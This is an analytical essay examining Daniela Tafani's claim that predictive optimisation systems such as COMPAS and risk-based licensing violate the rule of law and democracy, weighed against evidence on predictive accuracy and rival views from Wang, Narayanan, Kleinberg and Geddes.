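# Daniela Tafani's argument that predictive optimisation undermines the rule of law and democracy

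## What predictive optimisation is, and what Tafani asks about it

Daniela Tafani, a political philosopher at the University of Pisa, argues that predictive optimisation is incompatible with liberalism, the rule of law and democracy, and that states should ban it. Predictive optimisation is the use of automated decisions about people based on a statistical model's forecast of what each person will do, such as miss a court date, default on a loan, drop out of school or do badly in a job. In her main text on the subject, *Do AI Systems Have Politics?* (2024), Tafani argues that the political character of predictive optimisation is inherent in the practice. She holds that no redesign could remove it, and that the choice that matters is whether to adopt such systems at all.

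Tafani came to the subject from moral and legal philosophy. She is vice-president of the Italian Society of Kantian Studies and a Faculty Fellow at the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin. The Nexa Center lists her books on virtue and happiness in Kant and on what distinguishes a state from a band of thieves. Some of this background shows in her argument, which depends heavily on the distinction between persons, who have rights, and things, over which others exercise rights. She relies almost entirely on other people for the technical findings.

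### The texts

Tafani developed the argument in stages. In *Predictive Optimisation Systems Do Not Work, and They Infringe Rights*, a seven-page letter in the *Journal of Law, Market & Innovation*, Tafani (2023) argued that such systems cannot predict what an individual will do, and that using them for decisions about justice, health, education or credit violates rights that the law already protects. She looked favourably on a proposal by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri to treat high-risk AI as unlawful until the company behind it proves otherwise. She also wanted an outright ban on predictive optimisation wherever the decision has major consequences for someone's life, which does not quite fit with that proposal. She ended by asking why anyone uses these systems if they break the law and do not work.

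The longer paper is her answer. She announced a postprint, the accepted text before the journal's typesetting, on the Nexa Center's mailing list on 30 November 2023. A revision followed on 24 March 2024, and the journal *Etica & Politica* published the article later that year. The paper adds the work of Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology whom the letter does not mention. In the letter, Tafani describes predictive optimisation systems as defective products that break the law. From the postprint on, she also describes adopting them as a choice of political order.

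The differences between the postprint and the revision are small by comparison. Tafani added a criticism of the European Union's AI Act to the revised abstract. She writes that requiring only a risk assessment is like asking whether a despot is benevolent or malevolent. In the printed article, that passage appears in the conclusion.

Tafani (2025), in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* ("private governments and artificial intelligence"), restated the thesis without retracting any of it. The essay is mostly about the power of the large technology companies, and only part of one section covers predictive optimisation, which she calls an automation of the status quo. In her view, the systems fail at their declared function but work perfectly at reproducing existing inequalities while making a political decision look technical. Her new example is INVALSI, the body that tests Italian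 schoolchildren, which assigns individual pupils a mark of "fragility" based on opaque scores. Pupils of ten or eleven have to answer whether they think they will always have enough money to live on. She argues that using such data to build a model that predicts which children will drop out would amount to automating segregation by class.

### The definition and its edges

Tafani uses the term "predictive optimisation", which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined in *Against Predictive Optimization* for decisions that meet three conditions: the decision maker uses machine learning, the model predicts a future outcome, and the decision is about the person whose outcome it predicts. Machine learning here means software that derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote.

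"Optimisation" refers to how that rule is made. Developers pick a measurable outcome, called the target variable, such as re-arrest within two years. The training procedure then searches for the combination of facts about people that predicts the target most accurately. Officials who write an eligibility rule by hand can weigh several goals and argue about which facts should count, but predictive optimisation replaces that argument with accuracy at predicting the target.

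Wang and colleagues use four hypothetical ways of choosing college students to distinguish predictive optimisation from similar practices. In the first, a college admits everyone who has a test score above some threshold and at least one extracurricular activity. This is automation, but it involves no machine learning because a person wrote the rule. In the second, the college trains a model on the past choices of its admissions officers. This is machine learning, and the decisions are about individuals, but the model only imitates human judgements and forecasts nothing. In the third, the college ranks high schools by how well their pupils are likely to perform at college, and admits students from the top-ranked schools. This involves a forecast, but the decision is about schools. Only the fourth is predictive optimisation, because the college predicts each applicant's grade average at the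 end of the first year and selects applicants on that basis.

They sort real systems in the same way:

| System | Machine learning? | Future outcome? | Decision about an individual? | Predictive optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which scores defendants before trial for the risk that they will re-offend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PredPol, which selects areas for police to patrol | Yes | Yes | No | No |
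| Indiana's automated rules for welfare eligibility | No | No | Yes | No |
| Automated grading of essays in TOEFL, a test of English | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Google Maps' estimates of travel time | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Wang and colleagues admit that the boundary is unclear in practice. Some learned models are so simple that they resemble a hand-written rule, and often a judge or caseworker weighs the score alongside other things. They therefore treat the definition as an ideal type, a pure case with which real systems can be compared. The closer a system comes to it, the more strongly their seven criticisms apply, which are mostly about why the predictions disappoint. They also don't claim that systems outside the definition are acceptable. Indiana's welfare rules may be unjust, but the injustice would then lie in a rule that officials wrote and that a claimant could, in principle, read.

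Tafani repeats the definition almost word for word but then uses the term more loosely. Her examples include police software that forecasts who will offend or where offences will happen. Wang and colleagues leave out predictions of place, which are the kind PredPol makes. When she writes that governments still use predictive optimisation, she cites, among other sources, one about a tool the US Department of Homeland Security uses to detect "sentiment and emotion". Elsewhere she discusses software for spotting liars by their faces. Such software estimates a person's present state and need not forecast anything.

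The looseness probably does little harm to some of her points. Someone the police stop because software flagged the street may have as much trouble learning the reason as someone it flagged by name. But her central charge is that these systems treat people as things by purporting to predict what each person will do, and a map of likely burglaries doesn't predict what any particular person will do. The charge fits Wang and colleagues' definition much better than it fits her own list of examples.

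### Winner's two kinds of political artefact

Wang and colleagues observe that part of the appeal of predictive optimisation is that it "seems to remove politics from policymaking". Unlike a hand-written rule, a rule learned from data looks like a pattern in the world rather than somebody's opinion. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whose predicted risk of an accident in the next year is low enough. Nobody has to defend 16 as the minimum age any more, but families can no longer work out when a child will be eligible to drive, and rejected applicants cannot find out why they were turned down.

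Tafani thinks the technology is still political, and she draws on Winner to explain how. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, whose title she adapts, describes two ways in which a technical object can be political. In the first, people use the details of a design to settle a conflict. The famous example is the overpasses on Long Island, New York. As Tafani retells it, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses to keep out poor people and racial minorities who did not own cars. Historians dispute that story. Winner also gives the example of Cyrus McCormick, who installed expensive, inefficient moulding machines in his Chicago factory to destroy the skilled workers' union.

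Politics of this sort can be corrected, because raising the bridges lets the buses through. Winner also describes "inherently political technologies", which require a particular arrangement of power, or are at least strongly compatible with one, however people design them. One of his examples comes from Plato, who thought that a ship at sea needs a single captain and an obedient crew, so anyone who objects to that arrangement has to give up the ship. Another comes from Engels, who thought that a large factory needs centralised and authoritarian direction.

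Tafani classes predictive optimisation with the ship, so the doubts about the overpasses do little to weaken her argument. She argues that treating people as things is part of what the practice is, and that better data or a fairer model would therefore not change the relation between the institution and the person. She thanks an anonymous reviewer for making her realise that she had to explain this step.

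Most of the rest of the argument depends on this step, and Winner's category leaves it less secure than Tafani suggests. Saying that a technology *requires* an arrangement of power is a much stronger claim than saying that it is *strongly compatible* with one. Strong compatibility would justify suspicion and close supervision, but Tafani wants to conclude that no design choice makes a difference, and for that she needs the stronger claim. The old examples do not establish it, since one can at least imagine a factory run by its workers, and Engels's opinion does not settle whether it would last. So she has to show from the nature of predictive optimisation itself that every version of it must treat people as things.

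Winner calls adopting a technology without asking such questions "technological somnambulism". Tafani likens it to signing a series of social contracts and checking the terms only afterwards.

### One class of system, and three questions

Tafani's argument is about predictive optimisation rather than AI in general, and two exchanges on the Nexa mailing list show this more clearly than the article does. When she circulated the postprint, Maurizio Lana of the University of Eastern Piedmont replied that AI in the running of schools deserved much more attention. He wrote that education should help each pupil to grow in an individual way, and that managing it with AI negates this. Tafani (2023), in *Postprint*, agreed that education was decisive, but explained that she had kept to predictive optimisation because she believes it has inherent political properties. She added that some of the systems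 used in education lack these properties, and that developers could design those systems for emancipation instead of subjugation if AI were not at present a derivative of surveillance. That condition limits her concession, but the obstacle she names is how companies now gather data and make money, which could change while the technology stayed the same.

The subject came up again in January 2025, when Antonio (2025), a list member, proposed in *Proposta per un dibattito costruttivo sull'IA* that people name individual technologies instead of arguing about "AI". Tafani agreed that political properties need discussing system by system, and offered her article as an attempt to do so. Alfredo Bregni, another member, objected that every reasoned decision relies on some projection from the past, including an entrepreneur's business instinct, and that condemning one instrument for this was like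 blaming the knife. Tafani referred him to Wang and colleagues' definition and to her own article, but he complained that this didn't answer his objection.

That predictions extrapolate from the past is a weak objection on its own, since a loan officer with thirty years' experience does the same. Tafani's article provides the basis for a stronger objection. She says that a machine-learning system's decision allows no explanation and no appeal, whereas a loan officer can give reasons and hear an objection. Whether every learned model rules out explanation and appeal is a separate and partly technical question.

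A later message in the same thread proposed a different test, based on whether a method is effective in its setting and whether its use harms people's rights. Its writer thought that models of this kind suit human behaviour badly because people are free, but he recalled an Italian company whose system suggested where the next robbery would happen. He said it worked because it could detect that a gang was active in an area, and the gang did not bother to move. This is another forecast about places, a kind that Wang and colleagues exclude and Tafani includes.

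By the middle of the article, Tafani takes it as established that predictive optimisation does not predict. She then asks three questions that she thinks people should ask about any technology: what does it do, to whom, and for whom?

Tafani argues that predictive optimisation systems produce the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If skin colour predicts how likely the police are to stop someone, and the police act on that prediction, their stops will confirm it. This is slightly at odds with the claim that the systems do not work, because a forecast that brings about its own outcome will look accurate in the records.

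Tafani argues that predictive optimisation systems are used on people who neither make nor know about the choices behind the model, and that the most vulnerable of these people bear the burden of an uncertain future. She says the systems serve the technology companies that sell predictions, the firms that buy them, and governments, which gain an appearance of neutrality and some moral distance from what their decisions do to people.

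## Whether these systems can predict what individuals will do

Tafani relies mostly on a study by Wang and colleagues for her claim that predictive optimisation does not predict. They searched 387 sources, including newspaper articles about algorithms, machine-learning papers and prediction contests with cash prizes, and found 47 candidate systems. They chose eight that institutions use widely for serious decisions and that had enough documentation to study. These forecast outcomes such as re-offending before trial, child maltreatment, job performance, loan repayment and suicide.

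They also drew up seven flaws, following the steps by which developers build and use such a system:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who is likely to drop out may be moving to another city, and extra tuition will not keep her.
2. Developers often cannot measure the construct, meaning the thing they really want to know, so they predict a stand-in. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police look.
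3. The people in the training data differ from the people the model is used on. Some places use a pre-trial tool called the Public Safety Assessment although violent re-offending there is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, partly because people act on the spur of the moment.
5. Errors fall unevenly on different groups. If re-arrest is more common in one group than in another, a model whose scores mean the same thing in both will generally raise false alarms at different rates.
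6. People can contest a decision only if they get an explanation and a review. Both take staff time, which eats into the savings from automation.
7. People adapt to the measure. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and it is easy to guess the safer answer.

Wang and colleagues checked every flaw against every system and found some evidence in all 56 combinations. In their table, a full circle means that earlier research had shown the flaw in that system, and a half circle means that the evidence comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. More than half of the circles are half circles, including all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They attribute this to secretive companies and a lack of research, and deny that a half circle means weak evidence. But it does mean that nobody had shown the flaw in the system itself.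 They also drew the flaws from past controversies, so the table is not an independent test. It gives good reason to expect similar flaws in a ninth system, but it cannot show that every possible system would have them.

### Two records of accuracy

Wang and colleagues cite the best-known evidence on accuracy, a study of COMPAS by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. It found that COMPAS, which had access to 137 features (recorded facts about a defendant), performed almost the same as a simple model with two. People with little or no knowledge of criminal justice predicted re-offending about as well. The other 135 features therefore added very little, but this doesn't show that COMPAS predicts nothing, since the two features may carry real information.

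The second case is a tool that the healthcare software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The usual measure of such a tool is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Because sepsis is a biological event, the case is little evidence of whether human choices are predictable, but it is much better evidence that hospitals should not rely on a vendor's own figures.

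A model can also classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 defendants will miss their court date, and that a model is right about 80% of those who will and 80% of those who will not. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, so it is right about roughly one in six of the 230 people it flags. It classifies 800 of the 1,000 defendants correctly, whereas a model that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly.

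Yet the model has some predictive value, since about 17% of the flagged defendants will miss court, compared with 1.3% of the rest. Sending a reminder to everyone flagged would do almost no harm to the 190 people flagged by mistake, but jailing everyone flagged would lock up nearly five people who would have turned up for each one who would not.

### What the two critiques conclude

Wang and colleagues conclude that the systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. The public has accepted the systems because of those promises. Wang and colleagues still allow that some future application might avoid the flaws, and they see little harm in a travel agency guessing who is about to book a holiday. Their main demand is that developers bear the burden of proof by answering 27 questions before using a system, so that civil society does not have to prove harm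 afterwards, one system at a time.

Wang and colleagues have softened their wording since the early drafts. In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that their concerns about predictive optimisation "render it presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a system counts as unjustified until its developer answers the objections. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". This shifts the criticism from the right to exercise power to performance. The practical demand is the same in both versions, and they still call these systems "illegitimate by default" on their project website.

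Tafani goes further and writes that the systems "simply do not work", that no technical fix can help, and that they are based on pseudoscience. In her earlier letter, she compared faith in them to faith in astrology. She accuses their users of the AI functionality fallacy, a term she takes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors. People commit it when they assume that a system can do its task and don't check whether it does, or whether any system could. Her criticism fairly describes a hospital that buys a sepsis tool based on the vendor's AUC.

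The comparison with astrology is harder to defend. A horoscope would do no better than chance, an AUC of about 0.5, and even Epic's tool did better than that. Tafani makes the comparison on the grounds that nobody has found a causal link between the data about a person and the event that the system predicts. But prediction doesn't need one, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Causes matter when somebody wants to change the outcome or justify a penalty, and correlation alone is a poor guide for either purpose. It would be more accurate to say that the systems' predictions about individuals are too poor for the decisions that institutions base on them.

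### The defence of prediction

Defenders reply that officials have to decide somehow, and that the alternatives may be worse. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argue that many policy questions are "prediction policy problems", in which a forecast is all the decision maker needs. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only to know whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. One of their examples is joint replacement, where a patient who dies within a year has endured a painful operation for little benefit.

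Wang and colleagues answer that hardly any real problems resemble the umbrella example. By Kleinberg and co-authors' own figures, withholding surgery from the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. That is nearly four mistakes for every correct prediction, not far from the ratio in the missed court dates example. The model also doesn't account for how much each patient wants the operation.

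Kleinberg and co-authors' bail study is a more serious challenge. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that, in the study's simulation, releasing defendants according to predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities also fell. If this is right, a model that is wrong about many individuals can still be useful because it can do better than judges.

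Narayanan gives two reasons for caution. First, judges may not use the scores as assumed in the simulation. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, so white defendants gained more than black ones. Second, doing better than current practice may not be enough. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and they concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk.

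Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction against bureaucratic rules, the other usual alternative. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Johnson and Zhang argue that officials rarely say exactly what a rule is for or test whether it works, that rules turn incomes into crude categories such as "in poverty", and that organised groups lobby for places on the priority list. Wang and colleagues find this insightful, but reply that governments could test their rules, and that a well-designed points formula often predicts about as well as machine learning and is simple enough to work out by hand.

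That reply, together with the COMPAS result, seems to me to weaken the defence more than any claim that prediction is impossible.

If two facts about a defendant predict about as well as 137, a court can publish a formula that uses only those two, and defendants can check it. Prediction may well be more accurate than an official's intuition, but that does not by itself justify a complicated model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

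### Newer data and newer models

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) have since tested the limits of prediction on a larger scale in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used an American study that has followed children from birth, and predicted 484 outcomes at age fifteen from data collected up to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

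Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). Even for these, complex models did little better than simple ones. A model that used only two facts, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, predicted height about as well as the best of the thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median gain over a model with one feature was 0.01.

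*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) used records on about six million Dutch residents, far more than a small survey covers. In a contest, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, and some also worked with the national registers. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. Training a model on more than about 100,000 people barely improved its accuracy.

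The best model based on a much smaller survey did better in one respect, since 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did so, though it still missed a third of those who had one. This is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that such systems cannot predict. But much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children, and performance dropped substantially without that question. People could answer it honestly because their answers had no consequences for them. If a lender or a court asked about intentions and penalised certain answers, people would soon reply less honestly.

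The newer models in the contest included a transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) trained on life histories, and a language model fine-tuned on similar data. Both scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. An older method based on decision trees scored 0.59. The contest closed in October 2024, so it did not test the models of 2026.

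Others are more optimistic. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on life events written as sentences, hoping that what it had learned from other text would make up for the small size of surveys. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes a similar approach as effective for predicting who will move house. Cantrell and colleagues say it is an open question how well newer methods would predict the hundreds of outcomes they studied. So research has not yet shown whether newer models can predict what individuals will do much more accurately than earlier ones.

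Failed prediction contests cannot show that prediction will never improve. In *The Unpredictability Conundrum*, Recht (2025) points out that researchers can always try another variant of a method, and asks whether competitive testing could ever prove something unpredictable. Sivak and colleagues estimated a limit by simulating the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and failed contraception. Even a model with complete information about everything else would reach an F1 of only about 0.86 to 0.96, though this is still far above the best results, 0.59 and 0.76. Some of the gap may be chance that they did not simulate, and some may close with better data. The evidence gives much stronger support to Tafani's view that prediction is poor today than to her view that it can never improve.

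### Accuracy and benefit

Better predictions would not necessarily produce better decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that researchers should measure what happens to people when an institution starts using a system. Institutions usually act on the people with the highest predicted risk, but they could instead act on those whom intervention would help most. That requires estimating the average difference that the intervention makes for people with the same known characteristics, which Liu, Raji and colleagues write as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Y(1) is a person's outcome if the institution intervenes, Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, and X is what the institution knows about the person.

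The two approaches can choose different people. For example, tutoring might cut one student's risk of dropping out from 80% to 78%, and another's from 40% to 20%. Tutoring the student with the higher risk score would mean choosing the first, although the second student's risk would fall by ten times as much.

Results in education are mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The Georgia State result shows that the claim that these systems "do not work" is too sweeping if "work" means helping people. However, the trial tested a whole advising programme, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

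### Producing what they predict

Tafani says these systems bring about the outcomes they forecast, and Wang and colleagues describe some ways this can happen. A high risk score can lead to a higher bail amount, which can make re-offending more likely, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower less able to repay.

Tafani's claim that the systems cannot predict is compatible with this if she means that they cannot predict what people would have done anyway. Suppose that a lender has 1,000 identical borrowers, each with a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate. A model flags 500 of them at random, and the lender charges them more, which raises their chance of default to 20%. About 100 of the flagged borrowers will default, compared with about 50 of the others. The model will appear to have found the riskier borrowers, even though all of them were equally risky before the lender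 raised the rate.

This makes a good track record less reassuring. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which people can broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. The lender's default figures would be a poor public reason, since its own prices produced the difference.

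But Tafani can't claim that predictions fulfil themselves in general. If the systems reliably produced what they predicted, tests would show them to be accurate, and she relies on tests that show the opposite. Many decisions also make the predicted outcome less likely. Wang and colleagues mention a hospital model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk. A warning that a student may fail is supposed to prompt help that prevents the failure. Self-fulfilment is most plausible when the predicted outcome is the institution's own action, as when police predict whom they will stop.

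Tafani also says that the systems cannot predict but can manipulate and control. Control does not require prediction, because a bank can refuse a loan for a bad reason as effectively as for a good one. But someone who wants to manipulate people by choosing what to show them needs at least a rough idea of how they will respond, which is a kind of prediction.

### Why institutions use them anyway

Tafani argues that these systems are popular despite their poor predictions partly because the large technology companies make their money by collecting data about people and selling the promise of individual predictions. They therefore have little reason to care whether the predictions are accurate. Governments, she says, could restrict this surveillance but prefer to use it. Officials also gain the moral distance already mentioned, and any human overseer can take the blame when something goes wrong.

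The argument about officials is persuasive, and Narayanan reports something similar in private firms. He and Sayash Kapoor suspect that employers who buy unproven hiring software don't care whether it works. Interviews are not very effective either, and the software saves money, helps with legal defence and lets managers avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose.

Tafani's argument about large technology companies fits less well. Of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues studied, only the suicide-risk tool came from such a company, Facebook. A county government runs the child-maltreatment tool, and specialist vendors sell most of the others. Tafani says that machine learning needs computing infrastructure that only the largest companies can afford, but Cantrell and colleagues trained their millions of models in 959 hours of computing, or about 40 days on one machine. Access to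 personal data may be a greater obstacle than computing power, but courts, lenders and welfare offices already hold plenty of it.

Tafani adds that companies protect this business by talking about ethics. In the letter, she describes "AI ethics" as a commodity that universities supply and companies buy for their reputations, and treats "value alignment" and "algorithmic fairness" as interchangeable versions of it. In the 2024 article she adds "AI safety". She argues that such talk, which she calls ethics washing, shifts the question from whether to build a system to how to remove its biases, and so helps companies avoid regulation.

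Narayanan accepts part of the charge, saying that vendors of hiring software got good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products predicted job performance. But he says civil rights groups, academics and journalists built the movement for algorithmic fairness, and companies later co-opted it. Their pressure had results, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. A company's finding an idea useful does not show that the idea is empty or that its developers were trying to prevent regulation. The same applies to "AI safety", a label that many campaigners for binding law also use.

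Tafani's own sources make it hard to dismiss research on the ethics of AI for its company funding as broadly as she does. Her case against prediction rests chiefly on a paper by researchers in algorithmic fairness. Two of them co-wrote a textbook on the subject, and one, Solon Barocas, works at Microsoft Research. If company money were enough to discredit such research, she would have to give up this paper.

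## The argument that they contradict liberalism, the rule of law and democracy

Tafani's political argument is about what institutions do to people when they act on predictions, and it does not depend only on how poor the predictions are. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An institution that predicts a person's conduct in order to decide about that person treats the person as a thing.
2. Doing this is part of what predictive optimisation is, so no redesign can remove it.
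3. Liberalism and the rule of law require institutions to treat people as self-determining subjects who have rights.
4. Predictive optimisation is therefore incompatible with both.

Tafani doesn't number the steps. She also argues for the conclusion separately, taking several principles of the rule of law from the Italian philosopher Danilo Zolo and claiming that the systems violate each of them. That argument could succeed even if the first premise is false. Nobody appears to have published a reply to her article, so the objections have to come from related debates and her own sources.

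### Persons and things

Tafani briefly defends the first premise by saying that predictive optimisation assumes people have no agency. In her view, claiming to predict human behaviour as precisely as one can predict that milk will go bad is "tantamount to treating people as things".

But people constantly predict each other's behaviour without denying each other's agency. Someone who lends money to an honest friend expects to get it back because the friend is honest. Kant, the subject of some of Tafani's earlier work, wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that if we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, we could calculate their future conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that they were free. Risk scores are also much weaker predictions than the comparison with milk suggests, since a 20% risk of re-offending leaves an 80% chance that the person will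 not.

The premise is more plausible if it concerns how an institution uses a prediction. Katrina Geddes (2022) defends a version of this kind in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. Criminal courts traditionally justify punishment by examining what a defendant intended and was able to do. Geddes argues that when judges rely on risk scores, a defendant's own reasons for staying out of trouble matter less than the features she shares with people who re-offended in the past. In one of her examples, 99% of the audience at a concert did not buy a ticket. If a court uses that figure to convict someone who did buy a ticket, her choice to obey the law made no difference to what happened to her.

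Judges and parole boards make predictions too. Geddes (2023) notes that judges estimate what an injured person would have earned and which parent will provide the better home, and that criminal law is full of predictions. Statistical forecasts are not new either. The first parole prediction tool dates from 1927, and one of its 21 factors was the nationality or race of the prisoner's father.

Geddes accepts that locking people up for crimes they may commit erodes their autonomy whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction, because a prisoner has no chance to prove it wrong. She thinks algorithms make this worse. A score depends on the past behaviour of other people, which the defendant cannot change, and judges tend to give numbers more weight than a defendant's account of herself. A human judge can also decide that a particular case will be different. These are good reasons to prefer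 a hearing to a score, but some of them also count against parole boards, and they show only a difference of degree, while Tafani has to show that algorithmic prediction differs in kind from human prediction.

Geddes also supports the third premise only in part. She thinks the liberal picture of a bounded, self-determining individual hides how far people depend on one another, and how far crime depends on social conditions. She wants a new conception of the legal subject, and says she is not recommending a ban on algorithms in court.

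The second premise is harder to defend when an institution uses predictions to offer help. A court that sends reminders to defendants who are likely to forget their hearing treats them as people who can act on information. Tafani could reply, drawing on her worry about the "fragility" marks that Italian pupils receive, that a label meant to direct help can also sort children by class. That risk is serious, but if what schools do with the label determines whether it helps pupils or segregates them, then design and use matter more than the second premise allows.

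### Zolo's principles in West Dakota

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the basic requirement of the rule of law is that people in authority exercise power within established public norms, not arbitrarily. Zolo (2007), in *The Rule of Law*, divides this into two broad principles. The "distribution of power" limits the state by giving individuals rights they can enforce against it. The "differentiation of power" separates law from religion, ethics and the economy, and the functions of the state from one another.

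West Dakota, the imaginary state that licenses drivers by predicted accident risk, is a useful test of how Tafani applies these ideas. In Wang and colleagues' example, the state expects to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15% while licensing 10% more teenagers. Its model uses a broad range of data about their lives, including their behaviour at school, and neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors.

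The weakest of Tafani's four applications is that of Zolo's "unicity and individuality of the legal subject", which means that every member of the community can hold rights, whereas older legal systems distinguished between free men, servants and slaves. Tafani says this individuality is lost when institutions reduce people to bundles of data, extracted from parts of their lives and reassembled according to changing criteria. The West Dakota model does represent a teenager as a list of attributes, but a teenager it rejects can still own property, go to court and appeal, so she keeps her legal personality in Zolo's sense. *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms*, which draws on Michel Foucault, also disputes that prediction dissolves the individual, on the grounds that suspected deviants come under closer individual scrutiny.

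Tafani's argument about equality before the law is better. This principle requires that legally equivalent acts have the same legal consequences, and she objects that the systems group people by traits that have nothing to do with the case. Two West Dakota teenagers who drive equally well in the test may get different decisions because one of them lives in a poorer neighbourhood.

But statutes also classify people. Zolo himself notes that the law treats minors differently from adults, and previous offenders differently from people without a criminal record. The old minimum driving age of 16 was a crude prediction too, and it kept careful fifteen-year-olds off the road because of how other people their age drive. The best reply is that lawmakers chose age openly, for a reason connected with driving, and that everyone turns 16 eventually, whereas people don't get into a wealthier neighbourhood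 just by waiting. But this is an objection to using neighbourhood and wealth as inputs, and it largely wouldn't apply to a model that used only an applicant's own driving record.

Tafani's argument is strongest on legal certainty. Zolo says that citizens must be able to foresee, at least in principle, how the state will respond to their conduct, so laws must not be secret or retroactive. Tafani (2024) compares predictive optimisation to laws that are both secret and retroactive in the slides for a talk, *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* ("the political properties of artificial intelligence systems"). West Dakota fits the comparison well. Applicants do not know what counts against them, and a teenager's behaviour at school may have counted against her before anyone told her that she could be refused a licence because of it.

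The Supreme Court of Wisconsin tolerated something similar when Eric Loomis challenged his classification as a high-risk offender. The court acknowledged that it did not know how the software had calculated his risk score. As Geddes recounts, it still found that he had received due process, because he could check his answers to the questionnaire and dispute the score.

Tafani adds that when any correlation can make someone suspicious, every citizen is a suspect, as Hannah Arendt said of totalitarian states. The comparison is much too strong for West Dakota, where rejected teenagers face stigma and bullying but the state denies them only a licence.

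Her remaining principle is the differentiation of power. Because the models draw on data from every sphere of life, she argues, a person's health, religion or spending can decide a legal outcome. She calls the result a "dynamic *ancien régime*", a phrase she takes from Maria Chiara Pievatolo. In France before the Revolution, people's rights depended on the estate they belonged to, and Tafani thinks rights now depend on shifting statuses that nobody can inspect. In West Dakota, families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, so money helps them get a licence.

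Tafani's evidence here is thin. She mentions labels such as "heavy purchasers" of pregnancy tests and people who attend places of worship, but these come from a journalistic investigation of the 650,000 categories that advertisers use. She gives no example of a court or welfare office using them. Besides, eligibility for disability benefits already depends on health, and eligibility for means-tested support on income. Tafani could answer that a legislature has declared health or income relevant in those cases, whereas a model uses whatever correlates with the target.

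If so, her complaint is really about who decides which facts count. Zolo's principle of "statutory reservation", under which only the legislature may make rules about individual rights, addresses that question. Tafani doesn't use it, though it would arguably support her argument better than the principles she chose. Wang and colleagues observe that government agencies often don't realise they are delegating policy to developers when they buy such a system, and that courts all over the United States use COMPAS, which a private company developed.

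### Would a published formula be enough?

If secrecy is the main problem, West Dakota could publish its rule. Suppose it gives learner drivers two points for each speeding offence and three for each collision they cause, and refuses a licence to anyone with six points or more. Applicants could add up their own points, and appeal if the record was wrong.

People would adapt to a published formula, which is usually the purpose of law, though Wang and colleagues count it as a flaw because it makes predictions less accurate. A learner driver who slows down to avoid two points, for example, is doing what the state wants. Another reason to leave neighbourhood out of the formula is that families might move house for a better score, which is not a change the state is trying to bring about.

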